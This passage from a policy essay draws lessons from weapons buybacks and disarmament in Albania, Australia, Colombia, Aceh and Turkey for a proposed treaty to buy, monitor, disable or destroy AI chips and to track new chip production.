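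*Reintegrating Former Members of Nonstate Armed Groups* (Morel and Lulseged, 2025), a review of such trials, calls the fall in illegal work modest. It notes that the programme had no significant effect on the men's attitudes to violence or democracy, and judges the whole body of evidence too thin for strong policy recommendations. The trial also studied poor men choosing between jobs, a very different decision from a government's choice of whether to honour a treaty. Still, the lesson about timing plausibly applies to both, because a party that expects a future payment has something to lose.

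### Paying communities: Albania

Albania tried rewarding villages instead of individuals for handing in weapons. In 1997 fraudulent investment schemes collapsed, the state lost control, and crowds looted more than half a million weapons from army depots. The UN Development Programme then offered one district, Gramsh, public works such as roads, telephone lines and street lighting in return for weapons. Residents handed in roughly 6,000 guns and well over 100 tonnes of ammunition, and the UN later extended the approach to other districts.

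Nobody could profit by buying a cheap gun and handing it in, so the scheme avoided creating a market like Liberia's. Its weakness is that everyone gets the road, including anyone who keeps a gun. Neighbours can put pressure on holdouts in a village where people know who took what in 1997. That would be much harder among companies that keep their hardware secret from one another.

Collective benefits make more sense for countries than for companies. Scher and colleagues suggest offering other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses in return for joining their proposed treaty, and using sanctions if that fails. A country with a few thousand chips might let them be monitored in exchange for a share of a much larger data centre. Its companies would need a separate payment, or they would be in the same position as the man with the rifle.

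### Compulsory purchase: Australia

Australia made its gun buyback compulsory. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania in April 1996, the federal and state governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and most semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns. Owners had about a year to hand them in at prices set by make and model, after which they could be prosecuted for keeping them. The federal government paid for the buyback with a temporary income tax levy, and owners surrendered about 650,000 guns. Several states had never registered rifles, so nobody knows exactly how many owners kept.

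Making the purchase compulsory avoided several of the problems seen in Liberia. Owners couldn't hold out for a better price, the price lists matched payment to quality, and officials had no reason to ask whether anyone was a genuine fighter. But it depended on police and courts that could enforce a ban on people who mostly obeyed the law. The UN had no such police or courts in Liberia. No court could enforce a compulsory purchase on the United States or China either, although each government could impose one on its own companies.

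Australia is now attempting another national gun buyback, with less agreement between its governments. On 14 December 2025 attackers killed 15 people at a Jewish festival on Bondi Beach in Sydney, and in January the federal government passed a law for the buyback. By late August 2026 only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, two of the eight states and territories, had joined, according to Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026). The Australian Capital Territory had promised to take part but delayed joining until the federal government agreed to pay 75 percent of the cost of the buyback and its administration, and all the costs of destroying the guns.

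New South Wales began collecting guns on 2 November. It has limited most licence holders to four guns, and The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026) says it will pay up to A$1,000 for each gun above the limit. Owners of more valuable guns can wait for a second phase in early 2027, which pays up to A$10,000. The restrictions could affect 274,000 guns, according to Xinhua's *Australia's NSW to launch gun buyback scheme after Bondi Beach attack* (2026). Buying all of them at the ordinary rates of A$450 to A$1,000 would cost between A$123 million and A$274 million, but it is too early to know how many guns owners will hand in.

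Even inside one federation, governments that accepted the goal argued for months over who should pay. Two rival powers would have to agree on who pays before anyone bought a chip, and each would suspect the other of claiming payment for more chips than it gave up.

### Setting a price for chips

A flat payment per chip would repeat Liberia's mistake with the shotguns, because owners would sell their oldest chips and keep the fastest. Paying per unit of performance would only partly fix this. Newer chips also use less electricity for each calculation, so buyers will often pay more for the same computing capacity in a new chip than in an old one.

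Suppose an old chip has 0.3 H100-equivalents of capacity and would sell for $4,000, while a new one has 2.5 and would sell for $40,000. The prices are invented. Each H100-equivalent is then worth about $13,300 in the old chip and $16,000 in the new one, and three possible offers would have these results:

| Offer | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per chip | Owner gets $10,000 and sells | Owner gets $10,000 and refuses |
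| $14,000 per H100-equivalent | Owner gets $4,200 and sells | Owner gets $35,000 and refuses |
| $17,000 per H100-equivalent | Owner gets $5,100 and sells | Owner gets $42,500 and sells |

Under the first offer, the buyer spends $33,000 for each H100-equivalent it removes and gets none of the capacity that matters most. Under the second, it also gets only old chips, but at a fair price. Only the third offer brings in everything, and it overpays for the old chips. Setting a price for each chip model, as Australia did for guns in 1996, would waste less money, but someone would have to revise the list as resale prices moved.

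Disarmament offers a small precedent for pricing by quality. *Arms Recovery and Disarmament Efforts* (Berman, 2005) describes a programme in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003 that paid people for weapons and ammunition. Only those who had earned at least 8,000 CFA francs, about $14, were eligible for training. This was meant to reward people who gave up weapons in good condition.

A buyout at listed prices will not persuade owners who want chips for strategic reasons. A cloud company will sell a chip for slightly more than it expects to earn from it, but a government keeping a secret reserve in case the treaty fails values the same chip far above any market price. A buyout would therefore remove the commercial chips and leave the dangerous ones. It could still help inspectors by leaving them fewer chips and owners to check.

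Payments could also increase chip production. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, has recently kept about 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of making its products, so a standing offer at market price would give it a reason to make more chips just to sell them to the fund. The offer should therefore cover only chips made before a cut-off date, which can be checked against the manufacturer's records. The date should also fall before the announcement, or companies will rush to buy chips during the negotiations. Liberia's programme could not have checked when a rifle had entered the country, except for the few shipments the UN had traced.

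The seller also should not be able to spend the money on replacements. At Liberian prices, one $300 payment would have bought at least six more guns. A company that received $31,000 for an old chip could likewise buy a faster one, and the total computing capacity in private hands might rise. A buyout therefore makes sense only after inspectors control the supply of new chips.

A fund that paid slightly above the market price for chips would draw them out of countries that had not signed the treaty, where inspectors have no access, and this may be welcome. Ammunition smuggled into Liberia swelled the enrolment lists and drained the budget, but the rounds that the UN destroyed could no longer be used in the region's wars. The approach works only if the fund tests each chip before paying and pays for the chip itself, rather than making it a qualification for further benefits, as the Liberian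 programme did with guns.

### What the US Constitution requires

American chip owners would have a legal claim to payment. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, which courts usually measure by market value. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a requirement that raisin growers hand over part of their crop to the government, the Supreme Court confirmed that the clause covers movable goods as well as land. A treaty cannot override the Constitution, so if the US government agreed to seize chips, it would almost certainly have to pay for them.

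The US government would probably owe much less, and perhaps nothing, if it let owners keep their chips but banned certain uses. Courts weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, and owners usually lose. In an example close to disarmament, a 2018 federal rule classed bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, as machine guns and told owners to destroy or surrender them without payment. A federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation in 2021, reasoning that owners had never had a right to keep machine guns. The Supreme Court threw out the rule in 2024, but on the ground that bump stocks are not machine guns. AI chips are legal to own, so the government could not easily use the same argument.

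Monitoring falls between seizure and regulation. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that making a landlord accept a cable company's equipment on her roof was a taking, however little space it used. Owners could cite that case against a rule requiring cameras or security hardware to be permanently attached to their racks. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the court said that the state may demand access for inspections as a condition of a licence or permit. Making inspections a condition of a licence to run large clusters would therefore be legally safer, and much cheaper, than simply ordering owners to admit inspectors.

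The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would mix these cases. Inspecting large data centres in place looks like regulation, but a court could well treat the forced move of smaller clusters as a taking, even if the owners kept legal title.

Compensation at market value would also leave out much of what owners lose, since it generally covers the chips but not the profits a company hoped to make with them. For an AI developer whose business depends on training ever larger models, those profits may be the larger part of the loss, so it would lobby against the treaty.

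### What it would cost

At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $31,250 for an H100, the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $631 billion. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, a total of up to about $740 billion. Buying every chip would take about ten months of those four budgets, which also pay for buildings, power equipment and Amazon's warehouses.

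The estimate could be far too high or far too low. Most of the chips are used, and if the average chip has lost 40 percent of its value, the bill falls to about $380 billion. If the 20.2 million are physical chips and many are newer models that sell for more than an H100, the bill rises. Servers, cables and empty buildings would add to it. The treaty could also raise the price of existing chips if it restricted the production of new ones.

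A government that wanted to gather chips and keep them running could limit its purchases to the million or so that investigators might fail to trace. That would cost about $31 billion, or roughly two weeks of the four companies' spending. Owners with nothing to hide would probably come forward to sell.

Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to buying chips. The Liberian programme ran short of money because nobody knew how many people would claim. A chip fund could limit that risk by finalising its list of eligible serial numbers before making an offer.

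### Paying with access

A cheaper way to compensate owners is to let them keep using their chips remotely, as the draft treaty would. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant controls on the chips would later allow more kinds of work with fewer inspections, so remote use could become more valuable to owners over time.

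The coalition can also cut off access if a country cheats. Suppose a country's companies get computing time worth $1 billion a month for five years. If the coalition paid the whole $60 billion in advance, a country caught cheating after six months would keep all of it. If the coalition supplied the computing time monthly, the country would lose the remaining $54 billion, and even a 50 percent chance of being caught would make the expected loss $27 billion. The figures are invented, but Blattman and Annan's waiting men suggest the same principle. Liberia's second $150 payment applied it weakly, because fighters received everything they were owed within about three months.

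The arrangement has its own commitment problem, because a country that moves its chips abroad has to trust the host not to cut off its access during an unrelated quarrel over trade or territory. It also has to let its data pass through the host's buildings. Smaller countries would reasonably ask for sites on neutral ground, or for a rule that only proven violations could end access. Access would also be worth less if the treaty later had to restrict the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, since less work would be permitted.

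Access to chips would give the least leverage over the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Their chips would mostly stay in domestic data centres, where neither government could switch off the other's machines. Each could agree to keep some of its chips in a third country and forfeit them if it cheated. But neither would run its military work there, and a government that expected cheating to give it a decisive lead would accept losing those chips.

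## Colombia: storing, destroying and replacing what is handed in

A disarmament programme has to make sure that the weapons it collects are never used again, and Colombia did this unusually well. In 2017 the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a left-wing guerrilla army that had fought the state for more than 50 years, gave almost 9,000 weapons to the United Nations, which locked them up, moved them away and disabled them. But other armed groups had not signed the peace agreement and could still get guns. Today they have about twice as many members as the FARC had when it disarmed.

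### From the camps to the warehouse

The government and the FARC began a ceasefire in August 2016. A UN general coordinated the government officers, FARC members and UN observers who monitored it together. Their teams travelled with the guerrillas to the camps, investigated incidents and settled arguments about the rules. Jean Arnault, who headed the UN mission, called this arrangement unprecedented in ceasefire monitoring and reported very few violations, none of them part of a deliberate pattern (*Statement by Jean Arnault*, 2017). He was partly praising his own work, but the ceasefire did hold.

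The FARC handed its weapons only to the UN, so it never had to surrender them to the army it had fought. Two rival governments could divide the work in the same way, with joint teams monitoring the chips and a third party holding any taken out of service.

In February 2017 the mission counted 6,803 guerrillas arriving at the camps, and in March it registered 7,132 weapons there. The guerrillas began handing over 30 percent of these weapons on 7 June, another 30 percent on 14 June and the rest on 21 June. UN observers put the weapons in containers at the 26 camps, apart from 700 that guards kept until August to protect the camps. The FARC had registered slightly more than one weapon per fighter, whereas Liberia's programme collected about one gun for every four people.

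A second *Statement by Jean Arnault* (2017), dated 15 August, describes the removal of the containers by road and helicopter. The containers held 8,112 guns, including some from hidden stores. The mission burned nearly 1.3 million cartridges and destroyed mines, grenades and home-made explosives in the camps, because these were unstable.

The UN Mission in Colombia's *The UN Mission finalizes activities of neutralization of the FARC-EP armament* (2017) gives a final count of 8,994 weapons, including 6,177 assault rifles. The mission disabled the weapons and stored them in a central warehouse because the agreement had set them aside for peace monuments. The artist Doris Salcedo later had many of them melted down to make the floor of a memorial in Bogotá.

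### The caches that nobody reached

The FARC also told the UN where it had hidden weapons outside the camps. The list grew from 873 caches in mid-August to 1,027 in late September. FARC and UN teams, with support from the army, had emptied 77 by late June, 510 by mid-August and 750 by the time the UN mission's mandate ended on 26 September. The work was dangerous, and a police officer was hit on 6 August in a clash with an unidentified armed group, according to the UN Mission in Colombia. The mission gave the government the locations of the 277 unopened caches.

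Government forces had separately seized 351 FARC caches containing 599 weapons. Colombia Reports' *The final UN figures on the destruction of the FARC’s arsenal* (2017) puts the total number of caches at at least 1,358, about 50 percent above the first estimate. It counts 257 unopened caches, 20 fewer than the UN's own figures imply.

The 510 caches emptied by mid-August had held 795 guns and 22 tonnes of explosives. At that rate, the 277 unopened caches would have held about 430 guns and 12 tonnes of explosives, equal to 5 percent of the guns and nearly a third of the explosives that the FARC handed in. The number of guns may have been higher, because the UN's gun total rose by 882 while the teams emptied the last 240 caches they emptied. At this later rate, the unopened caches would have held about 1,000 guns.

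The FARC disclosed most of its weapons caches, whereas the guerrillas in El Salvador had concealed theirs, but the UN ran out of time to collect what the FARC disclosed. A chip agreement should also allow for late declarations and let inspectors stay longer than a few weeks after the deadline.

### After the FARC left

The FARC's fighters left large areas that the state was slow to occupy. According to the UN's annual human rights report, described in Arab News' *Human rights situation in Colombia is backsliding*, rebels and drug traffickers now fight over that territory, and the number of people displaced by violence rose 85 percent in a year.

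Some of the combatants come from the FARC itself. Part of the organisation refused to disarm in 2016, and Iván Márquez, who had led its negotiators, announced a return to arms in 2019. The dissidents have since split into factions that fight each other. One of them, the Estado Mayor Central, set a roadside bomb that killed 21 civilians in April, according to the Secretary-General's June report (United Nations, 2026). A month later it fought a rival in Guaviare, where officials recovered close to 50 bodies, including those of 11 children.

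Illegal armed groups had about 15,000 members in 2022 and 28,000 in 2026, according to government data reported in Global Issues' *Colombia peace deal must endure as insecurity grows, Security Council hears* (2026). President Abelardo de la Espriella, who took office in August, argues that the peace process has failed. His foreign minister told the Security Council that the groups had grown from 6,000 members to almost 30,000 since the agreement, but ABC News' *Colombia's new government* (2026) notes that nobody could independently verify the figures. The UN's envoy instead says that violence is worst where the state has done too little to carry out the agreement, according to Global Issues' *Colombia* (2026).

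The UN had counted 493 killings of former fighters by late June 2026 and 501 by mid-October. The special peace tribunal that the agreement created counts 533 up to 30 October, along with 1,584 people displaced, 31 disappeared and 34 kidnapped, according to El País' *Firmantes del Acuerdo de Paz han sufrido homicidios y otras violencias* (2026). The killings had seemed to be slowing, as the UN Verification Mission in Colombia recorded ten in one quarter of 2025 but only five in the first half of 2026. By late September, however, that year's total had reached 12, according to *12 signatories of Colombia’s peace process killed so far in 2026* (Dorado Suaza, 2026).

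The UN has counted 501 deaths among the roughly 14,000 people who laid down their weapons, or 3.6 percent. The government counts 132,930 murders in Colombia over roughly the same decade, about 0.26 percent of the population. Former fighters have died at about 14 times the national murder rate, although many are men living in the most dangerous regions and would have faced a high risk anyway. Prosecutors have won 109 convictions for attacks on former fighters, only five of them against the main instigators.

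More than 11,000 former fighters are still in the reintegration programme, so most of the FARC did not go back to war, but their protection is weakening. In February the reintegration agency ended the monthly allowance for about 2,600 people with formal jobs. In October the Security Council extended the UN mission for a year but ended its monitoring of rural reform, according to Xinhua's *Security Council renews mandate of UN Verification Mission in Colombia* (2026).

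The UN counted the weapons, but this could not protect the people who had given them up from groups outside the deal. States that gave up AI chips would need similar protection, because a country outside the agreement could overtake them even if every member complied.

Destroying the FARC's guns did not make guns scarce either. In the new government's first 60 days, its forces took 3,414 firearms out of circulation, more than a third of the number the FARC handed in. Many probably came from ordinary criminals, but armed groups can evidently replace the guns they lose.

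### Four ways to treat collected chips

Inspectors could let collected chips run under supervision, switch them off and check that they stay off, remove or break something they need to work, or destroy them. The times in the table are rough estimates, since nobody has tried this with a large data centre.

| Treatment | What it can prove | Time to reverse it | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored use | What work the chips are doing, if the monitoring is good | Hours | Little, apart from forbidden work |
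| Verified power-off | That the chips are doing no work | Days | All income while they are off |
| Disabling | That the chips cannot run without a repair or a missing part | Weeks to months | Income, plus the cost of repair |
| Destruction | That these chips will never run again | Impossible; the owner needs new chips | Everything except scrap |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on monitoring chips that remain in use. If monitoring cannot give enough assurance, the chips must be powered off, and inspectors must keep verifying that they are not running. Koopmanschap and Barten would shut down the whole site as a last resort, and consider this reliable because an operator can cut the power from a single point. But a government that expelled the inspectors could restore the power from the same point. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only what is technically possible, not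 whether a state would cooperate.

A major advantage of power-off is that an inspector can verify it by checking a meter and some seals, without seeing any code, data or weights. A government that refused to let foreigners examine its army's computing work might still let them confirm that the power was off.

The treatments differ mainly in how much they delay a breakout. If D is the time needed to get the chips running again, the earlier formula becomes

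T = D + C / (N × r)

Take a site with 100,000 H100s and suppose that restarting it takes three days, while replacing missing parts takes 90. Both delays are invented.

| Treatment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored use | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| Verified power-off | 3.1 days | 15 days |
| Disabling | 90 days | 102 days |

Turning the chips off gives other states much more warning of a small run but little more warning of a large one. Disabling the cluster by removing a part helps in both cases, provided the part is hard to replace. Inspectors could take the network switches that let the chips work together and store them in a third country, or they could take the servers themselves. The 12,500 servers at such a site would weigh about 1,600 tonnes, or roughly 80 lorry loads, so politics would be a bigger obstacle than transport.

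A built-in kill switch would let officials disable chips remotely. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept hardware that its rival might be able to turn off.

Long storage makes less sense for chips than for rifles. If chips lost 30 percent of their resale value each year, 100,000 chips bought for $3.1 billion ($31,250 each) would be worth about $1.1 billion after three years in a warehouse. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, a cheat who seized the chips after three years would need only a twenty-seventh as much computation to train an equally capable model. The owner would therefore have less reason to keep the chips as they became more dangerous to store.

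Destruction would remove that danger, but it would also end the chips' safe uses and leave a state, like Walter's disarmed rebels, unable to respond to a violation. The FARC accepted that position, but the Colombian army didn't have to. Two equal powers could more easily agree to destroy old and surplus chips in matching amounts and keep the rest running under supervision.

### What a destruction certificate must prove

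Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as working until the technical staff certify its destruction. This rule matters because factories and data centres discard chips all the time. If a factory made a million H100s a year and falsely reported 5 percent of them as defective, the missing 50,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days.

A destruction certificate is reliable only if inspectors have correctly identified the chips. An owner could buy dead chips, relabel them with the serial numbers of registered chips and hand them in while the registered ones went elsewhere. If a chip still works, inspectors should compare the serial number stored inside it with the register. They should also investigate any owner who hands in an unusual number of dead chips. In Colombia, the UN could check weapons against a register because it had recorded them in the camps three months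 before collecting them.

The staff would also have to destroy the processor and its memory, since breaking the circuit board is not enough. Workshops in China have taken processors off gaming cards and mounted them on new boards for AI work. DDR officials face the same problem when burned rifles still have usable parts.

### Controlling new chips

Colombia's armed groups could replace lost guns, but replacing advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, TSMC makes the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also dominates packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale. Because so few companies are involved, they think a complete halt to production would be feasible as a fallback if inspectors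 could not track the chips.

Because separate companies make the memory and package the chips, inspectors can also check one company's records against another's. An H100 uses five working stacks of memory. Suppose that memory makers sold five million stacks in a year and the packaging plants reported 900,000 finished chips, which would use 4.5 million. Inspectors would ask to see the remaining 500,000 stacks, which would be enough for another 100,000 chips. A cheat would have to falsify the records of several companies, probably in different countries. Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of accounting for uranium and plutonium.

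Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would track chip production, but only three include factory inspections. Without inspections, tracking would depend on the manufacturers' own paperwork.

### Chinese production and other weak points

China is the most important exception to the narrow supply chain. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell it extreme ultraviolet machines, but the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei with older machines. The older machines have to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. The draft treaty explicitly covers such hardware, and its examples of clusters that need monitoring include Huawei's CloudMatrix 384.

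If China joined, evidence would be the weak point. American inspectors could check Chinese purchases from TSMC against Taiwanese records, but for chips made entirely in China, all the records would come from Chinese companies. The more of the supply chain China builds at home, the less outsiders can check one company's records against another's. Inspectors would need to be inside SMIC's factories, and Beijing would reasonably demand the same access to factories in the United States.

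If China stayed out, the other members could deny it foreign chips and equipment but could not halt its factories. Controls on new chips might then slow China while stopping everyone else, and the other members would have a strong reason to leave.

Another gap is gaming cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. The draft treaty counts any hardware that can be repurposed for AI. By its measure, an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a third of an H100's capacity, so 48 of them in one building would exceed the limit of 16 H100 equivalents. Gaming cards would be far harder to track than data-centre chips because shops sell them to the public.

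The supply chain could also widen to include simpler factories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories for frontier chips to remain infeasible in the coming years, but simpler ones would be enough if dangerous models came to need less computing power. They think such a factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes it more likely that bottlenecks in the supply chain will loosen, and that an approach to AI other than deep learning might need far fewer chips.

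### States and firms outside the agreement

The FARC's agreement did not bind the National Liberation Army, now the largest remaining rebel group, or the Clan del Golfo, a drug cartel. Governments have since had to deal with such groups one at a time. Ninety-nine members of one group assembled and disarmed in Putumayo on 18 June 2026. But at the time, the Attorney General's office was insisting that talks with armed groups make verifiable progress before the government set up such assembly zones.

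An AI agreement could leave similar gaps. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. They say nobody knows how far any of these developers would be from superintelligence.

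The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them too. That is a good record for a treaty meant to limit the spread of weapons, but it would be a failure by the standard of Scher and colleagues, who think that a single country building superintelligence could kill everyone. Their draft would therefore let only members own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Members would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against its development elsewhere. A government that disagreed about the danger would see this as two great powers deciding what it may own.

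Outsiders should still find it harder to fill the gap than Colombia's armed groups did. Those groups could use money from drugs and illegal mining to recruit locally and buy guns. A company in a non-member country could attract the customers and engineers of firms that had stopped, but it couldn't easily buy the chips it would need. This depends on how many chips are already in non-member countries when the agreement starts.

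Companies in member countries could not opt out, because each government would have to forbid anyone in its jurisdiction from training above the cap. They might still move researchers abroad or rent computing power from a non-member. Negotiators therefore have good reason to recruit countries with large data centres before the rules take effect, since an export ban cannot remove chips a country already has.

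## Aceh: matched steps and a deal between rivals

The FARC handed in most of its weapons within a few weeks and then had to trust the Colombian state to keep its promises. In Aceh, a province at the northern tip of Sumatra, the Indonesian government and a separatist army exchanged concessions in four equal stages. Rival governments that both had chips to give up might prefer that method.

The Free Aceh Movement (GAM) had fought for independence since 1976, in a war that killed an estimated 12,000 to 15,000 people. It gave up that aim in August 2005, when it signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Indonesian government in Helsinki. Martti Ahtisaari, who had earlier inspected the IRA's arms dumps, mediated. GAM promised to demobilise 3,000 fighters and hand over 840 weapons in four rounds between 15 September and 31 December. Indonesia promised to withdraw, also in four rounds, all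 the soldiers and police it had brought in from outside Aceh. It could keep 14,700 local soldiers and 9,100 local police in the province.

### Four rounds

Beeck's *Re-paving the road to peace* reconstructs the process from interviews in Aceh and the monitors' records. Between the 10th and 20th of each month, GAM had to hand over 210 weapons, a quarter of the 840. Once the monitors had verified this, Indonesia had to withdraw a quarter of its outside forces, which it usually did by the end of the month.

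GAM told the monitors the general area of a handover two days ahead and the exact place three hours ahead. The monitors photographed each weapon, sawed it into three pieces and gave the scrap to the government, often while villagers and journalists watched. An Indonesian general, a former rebel commander and the head of the monitoring mission cut up the last weapons together, according to The Star's *Last rebel guns destroyed in Indonesia's Aceh* (2005).

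| Round (2005) | Weapons handed over | Rejected | Accepted | Soldiers and police withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 279 | 36 | 243 | 7,971 |
| October | 291 | 58 | 233 | 7,147 |
| November | 286 | 64 | 222 | 6,946 |
| December | 162 | 20 | 142 | 9,778 |
| Total | 1,018 | 178 | 840 | 31,842 |

The totals differ slightly between sources. Beeck gives 31,681 soldiers and police, 161 fewer than the sum of the monthly figures, and the Peace Accords Matrix figure is 1,011 weapons handed over.

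GAM, the weaker side, moved first every month. An Indonesian officer told reporters that his troops would leave their posts only after the army had seen the weapons handover begin, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. By the end of November, GAM had delivered 83 percent of its weapons and Indonesia had withdrawn 69 percent of its outside forces. If either side had stopped, the other would have lost only about one round of concessions, which is the main attraction of matched steps.

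The steps matched in timing but not in substance. GAM ended with no declared weapons, while Indonesia kept 23,800 armed men in the province. On the day of the signing, the American journalist Allan Nairn objected that the deal disarmed only one side (*Clarity Achieved, Oppressors Still in Place*, 2005). The agreement required notice before Indonesia moved any unit larger than a platoon, but a local human rights monitor told Nairn that a single platoon was enough for a massacre.

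### Arguments over what counted

Nobody knew how many weapons GAM had. Indonesian intelligence estimated about 2,100 in April 2003, and other estimates ranged from 1,000 to 1,500 firearms. By these estimates, the 840 weapons were between 40 and 84 percent of the arsenal, although GAM may have lost some weapons in the fighting after 2003. Beeck treats the 840 mainly as a symbol of commitment.

Both sides had agreed that only working weapons would count towards the 840. Indonesia disputed 52 home-made grenade launchers from the first two rounds because the agreed criteria described a standard firearm as factory-made, but the monitors accepted them since they worked. After the third round, Indonesia was disputing 67 weapons, and the head of the mission, the Dutch diplomat Pieter Feith, accepted three and rejected 64.

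The process nearly stalled at that point, because GAM said it had no more weapons to hand in. After intense negotiations, it produced another 162, of which the monitors accepted 142. It then confirmed in writing that it had no more weapons under its command in Aceh. The monitors could not prove this, but GAM had reached the number Indonesia had agreed to.

Chip inspectors would face similar arguments over broken chips, gaming cards and how many H100-equivalents a Huawei chip is worth. An agreement should set the criteria in advance and name someone to rule on cases the criteria don't cover.

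### Monitors without guns

The European Union, Norway, Switzerland and five Southeast Asian countries supplied about 240 monitors. Indonesia and GAM had ruled out the UN, whose role in East Timor's independence had made it unwelcome in Indonesia. An advance team of 80 was in place on the day of the signing, a month before the full mission began.

The monitors were unarmed, but the agreement let them go anywhere in Aceh, and neither party could veto their work. Feith could investigate complaints and make binding rulings. If that failed, Ahtisaari, as chairman of the organisation that had mediated the talks, could make the final ruling. Representatives of both sides also met regularly, in meetings chaired by the monitors, to settle incidents before they grew.

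GAM trusted the monitors with information it withheld from the government. When an Indonesian general demanded the names of the 3,000 fighters due to receive help, GAM refused, partly because it feared for their safety. In late 2006 it gave the list to the monitors, who passed it to the agency that distributed the help.

The mission could not have fought anyone who broke the deal, so it does not meet Walter's conditions for a credible guarantor. It provided verification and operational support, which Dwyer calls the weaker guarantees. Aceh shows that rebels will sometimes disarm without an outside army to protect them, though GAM got a lot in return.

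### Why else the deal held

The sequence of steps was only one of several things that had changed since two earlier accords failed. The first, a truce in 2000, did not stop the fighting. The second, in December 2002, had foreign monitors and promises of money from donors, but collapsed the following May, when Indonesia declared a military emergency. The accord had left the main dispute open, because GAM refused to disarm immediately or to accept autonomy instead of independence.

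The 2005 agreement settled that dispute. Aceh gained wide powers of self-government, the right to form local parties, and 70 percent of the revenue from its oil and gas. By Beeck's account, the province had previously received only about 0.5 percent of its resource revenue. Indonesia also promised an amnesty within 15 days, before GAM had to surrender any weapons. By the end of 2006, Irwandi Yusuf, who had represented GAM in dealings with the monitors, was about to lead the provincial government.

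Secret talks had begun after Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono won the presidential election two months before the tsunami of 26 December 2004. The tsunami seems to have sped up the process. It left at least 156,000 people in Aceh dead or missing and half a million homeless, according to CBS News, and both sides said they did not want to add to the suffering. It also opened a closed war zone to foreign aid workers and journalists.

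GAM was also weak. Before the withdrawal, Indonesia had about 55,000 soldiers and police in Aceh, or roughly 18 for every fighter GAM agreed to demobilise. Both sides had reportedly concluded that neither could win militarily, but Indonesia was in no danger of losing. It could tolerate GAM keeping a few hundred rifles, and it could have sent its troops back if GAM had cheated.

With so many causes and one case, nobody can say how much the four rounds contributed. I think they probably kept a deal that both sides wanted from collapsing over who should go first, but would not have produced the deal by themselves.

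### The PKK: give up everything, then see

Turkey has chosen nearly the opposite order with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which has fought the Turkish state since 1984 in a conflict that has killed more than 40,000 people. The PKK announced in May 2025 that it would disarm and disband, after a call from its imprisoned founder, Abdullah Öcalan. Parliament passed a law on what PKK members would get in return only in August 2026, by 468 votes to 88, according to Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026). The law excludes Öcalan and the senior leaders.

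The law took effect on 18 August, but PKK members could not benefit from it immediately. Turkish security agencies must first determine that the PKK has ceased to exist and surrendered all its weapons and ammunition, and the National Security Council must then confirm the finding, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026). Members can then apply to have prosecutions and prison sentences postponed for five or ten years. Courts cancel the postponement for anyone who commits a terrorism offence in that time. The law does not cover intentional killings.

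| | Aceh, 2005 | PKK, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to surrender | 840 weapons | All weapons and ammunition |
| Who verifies | European and Southeast Asian monitors | Turkish security agencies, working with Iraqi authorities |
| Legal relief | Amnesty due before the first handover | Deferred prosecutions after the last one |
| State's other concessions | Troop withdrawals after each round, self-government, oil and gas revenue | No matching withdrawals or political reforms in the law as reported |

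Most of the PKK's fighters were in northern Iraq. Turkey's intelligence service planned to watch 72 PKK positions until 1 October while fighters left and emptied their weapons depots, according to Kurdistan24's *Turkey to Monitor 72 PKK Camps as Disarmament Process Enters Implementation Phase* (2026). Turkey said the PKK would start handing its weapons to the Iraqi government in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *PKK set to surrender weapons to Iraq in October*.

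The order of steps is now itself in dispute. Cemil Bayık, a PKK leader, complained that the law did not clearly link giving up weapons to entering democratic politics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *PKK warns Turkey disarmament process could stall without political reforms*. On 8 October the PKK said that its last fighters had left Turkey. The Levant Files' *PKK Says Its Last Fighters Have Left Turkey* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, notes that no independent body had verified an inventory of fighters or weapons, and that the PKK still wanted Öcalan's freedom and enforceable political guarantees.

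Some disarmament has gone ahead anyway. On 26 October, Iraqi forces took over positions from a PKK-linked group in Sinjar, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *PKK-linked group in Iraq's Sinjar begins disarmament, integration process*. By late November, Inkstick's *After the PKK Disarms, What Future Awaits Its Fighters?* (2026) described the PKK as disarmed, but its members' political participation and reintegration as still unsettled. A group that has decided to stop fighting may disarm without matched steps. It is too early to tell whether this peace will last.

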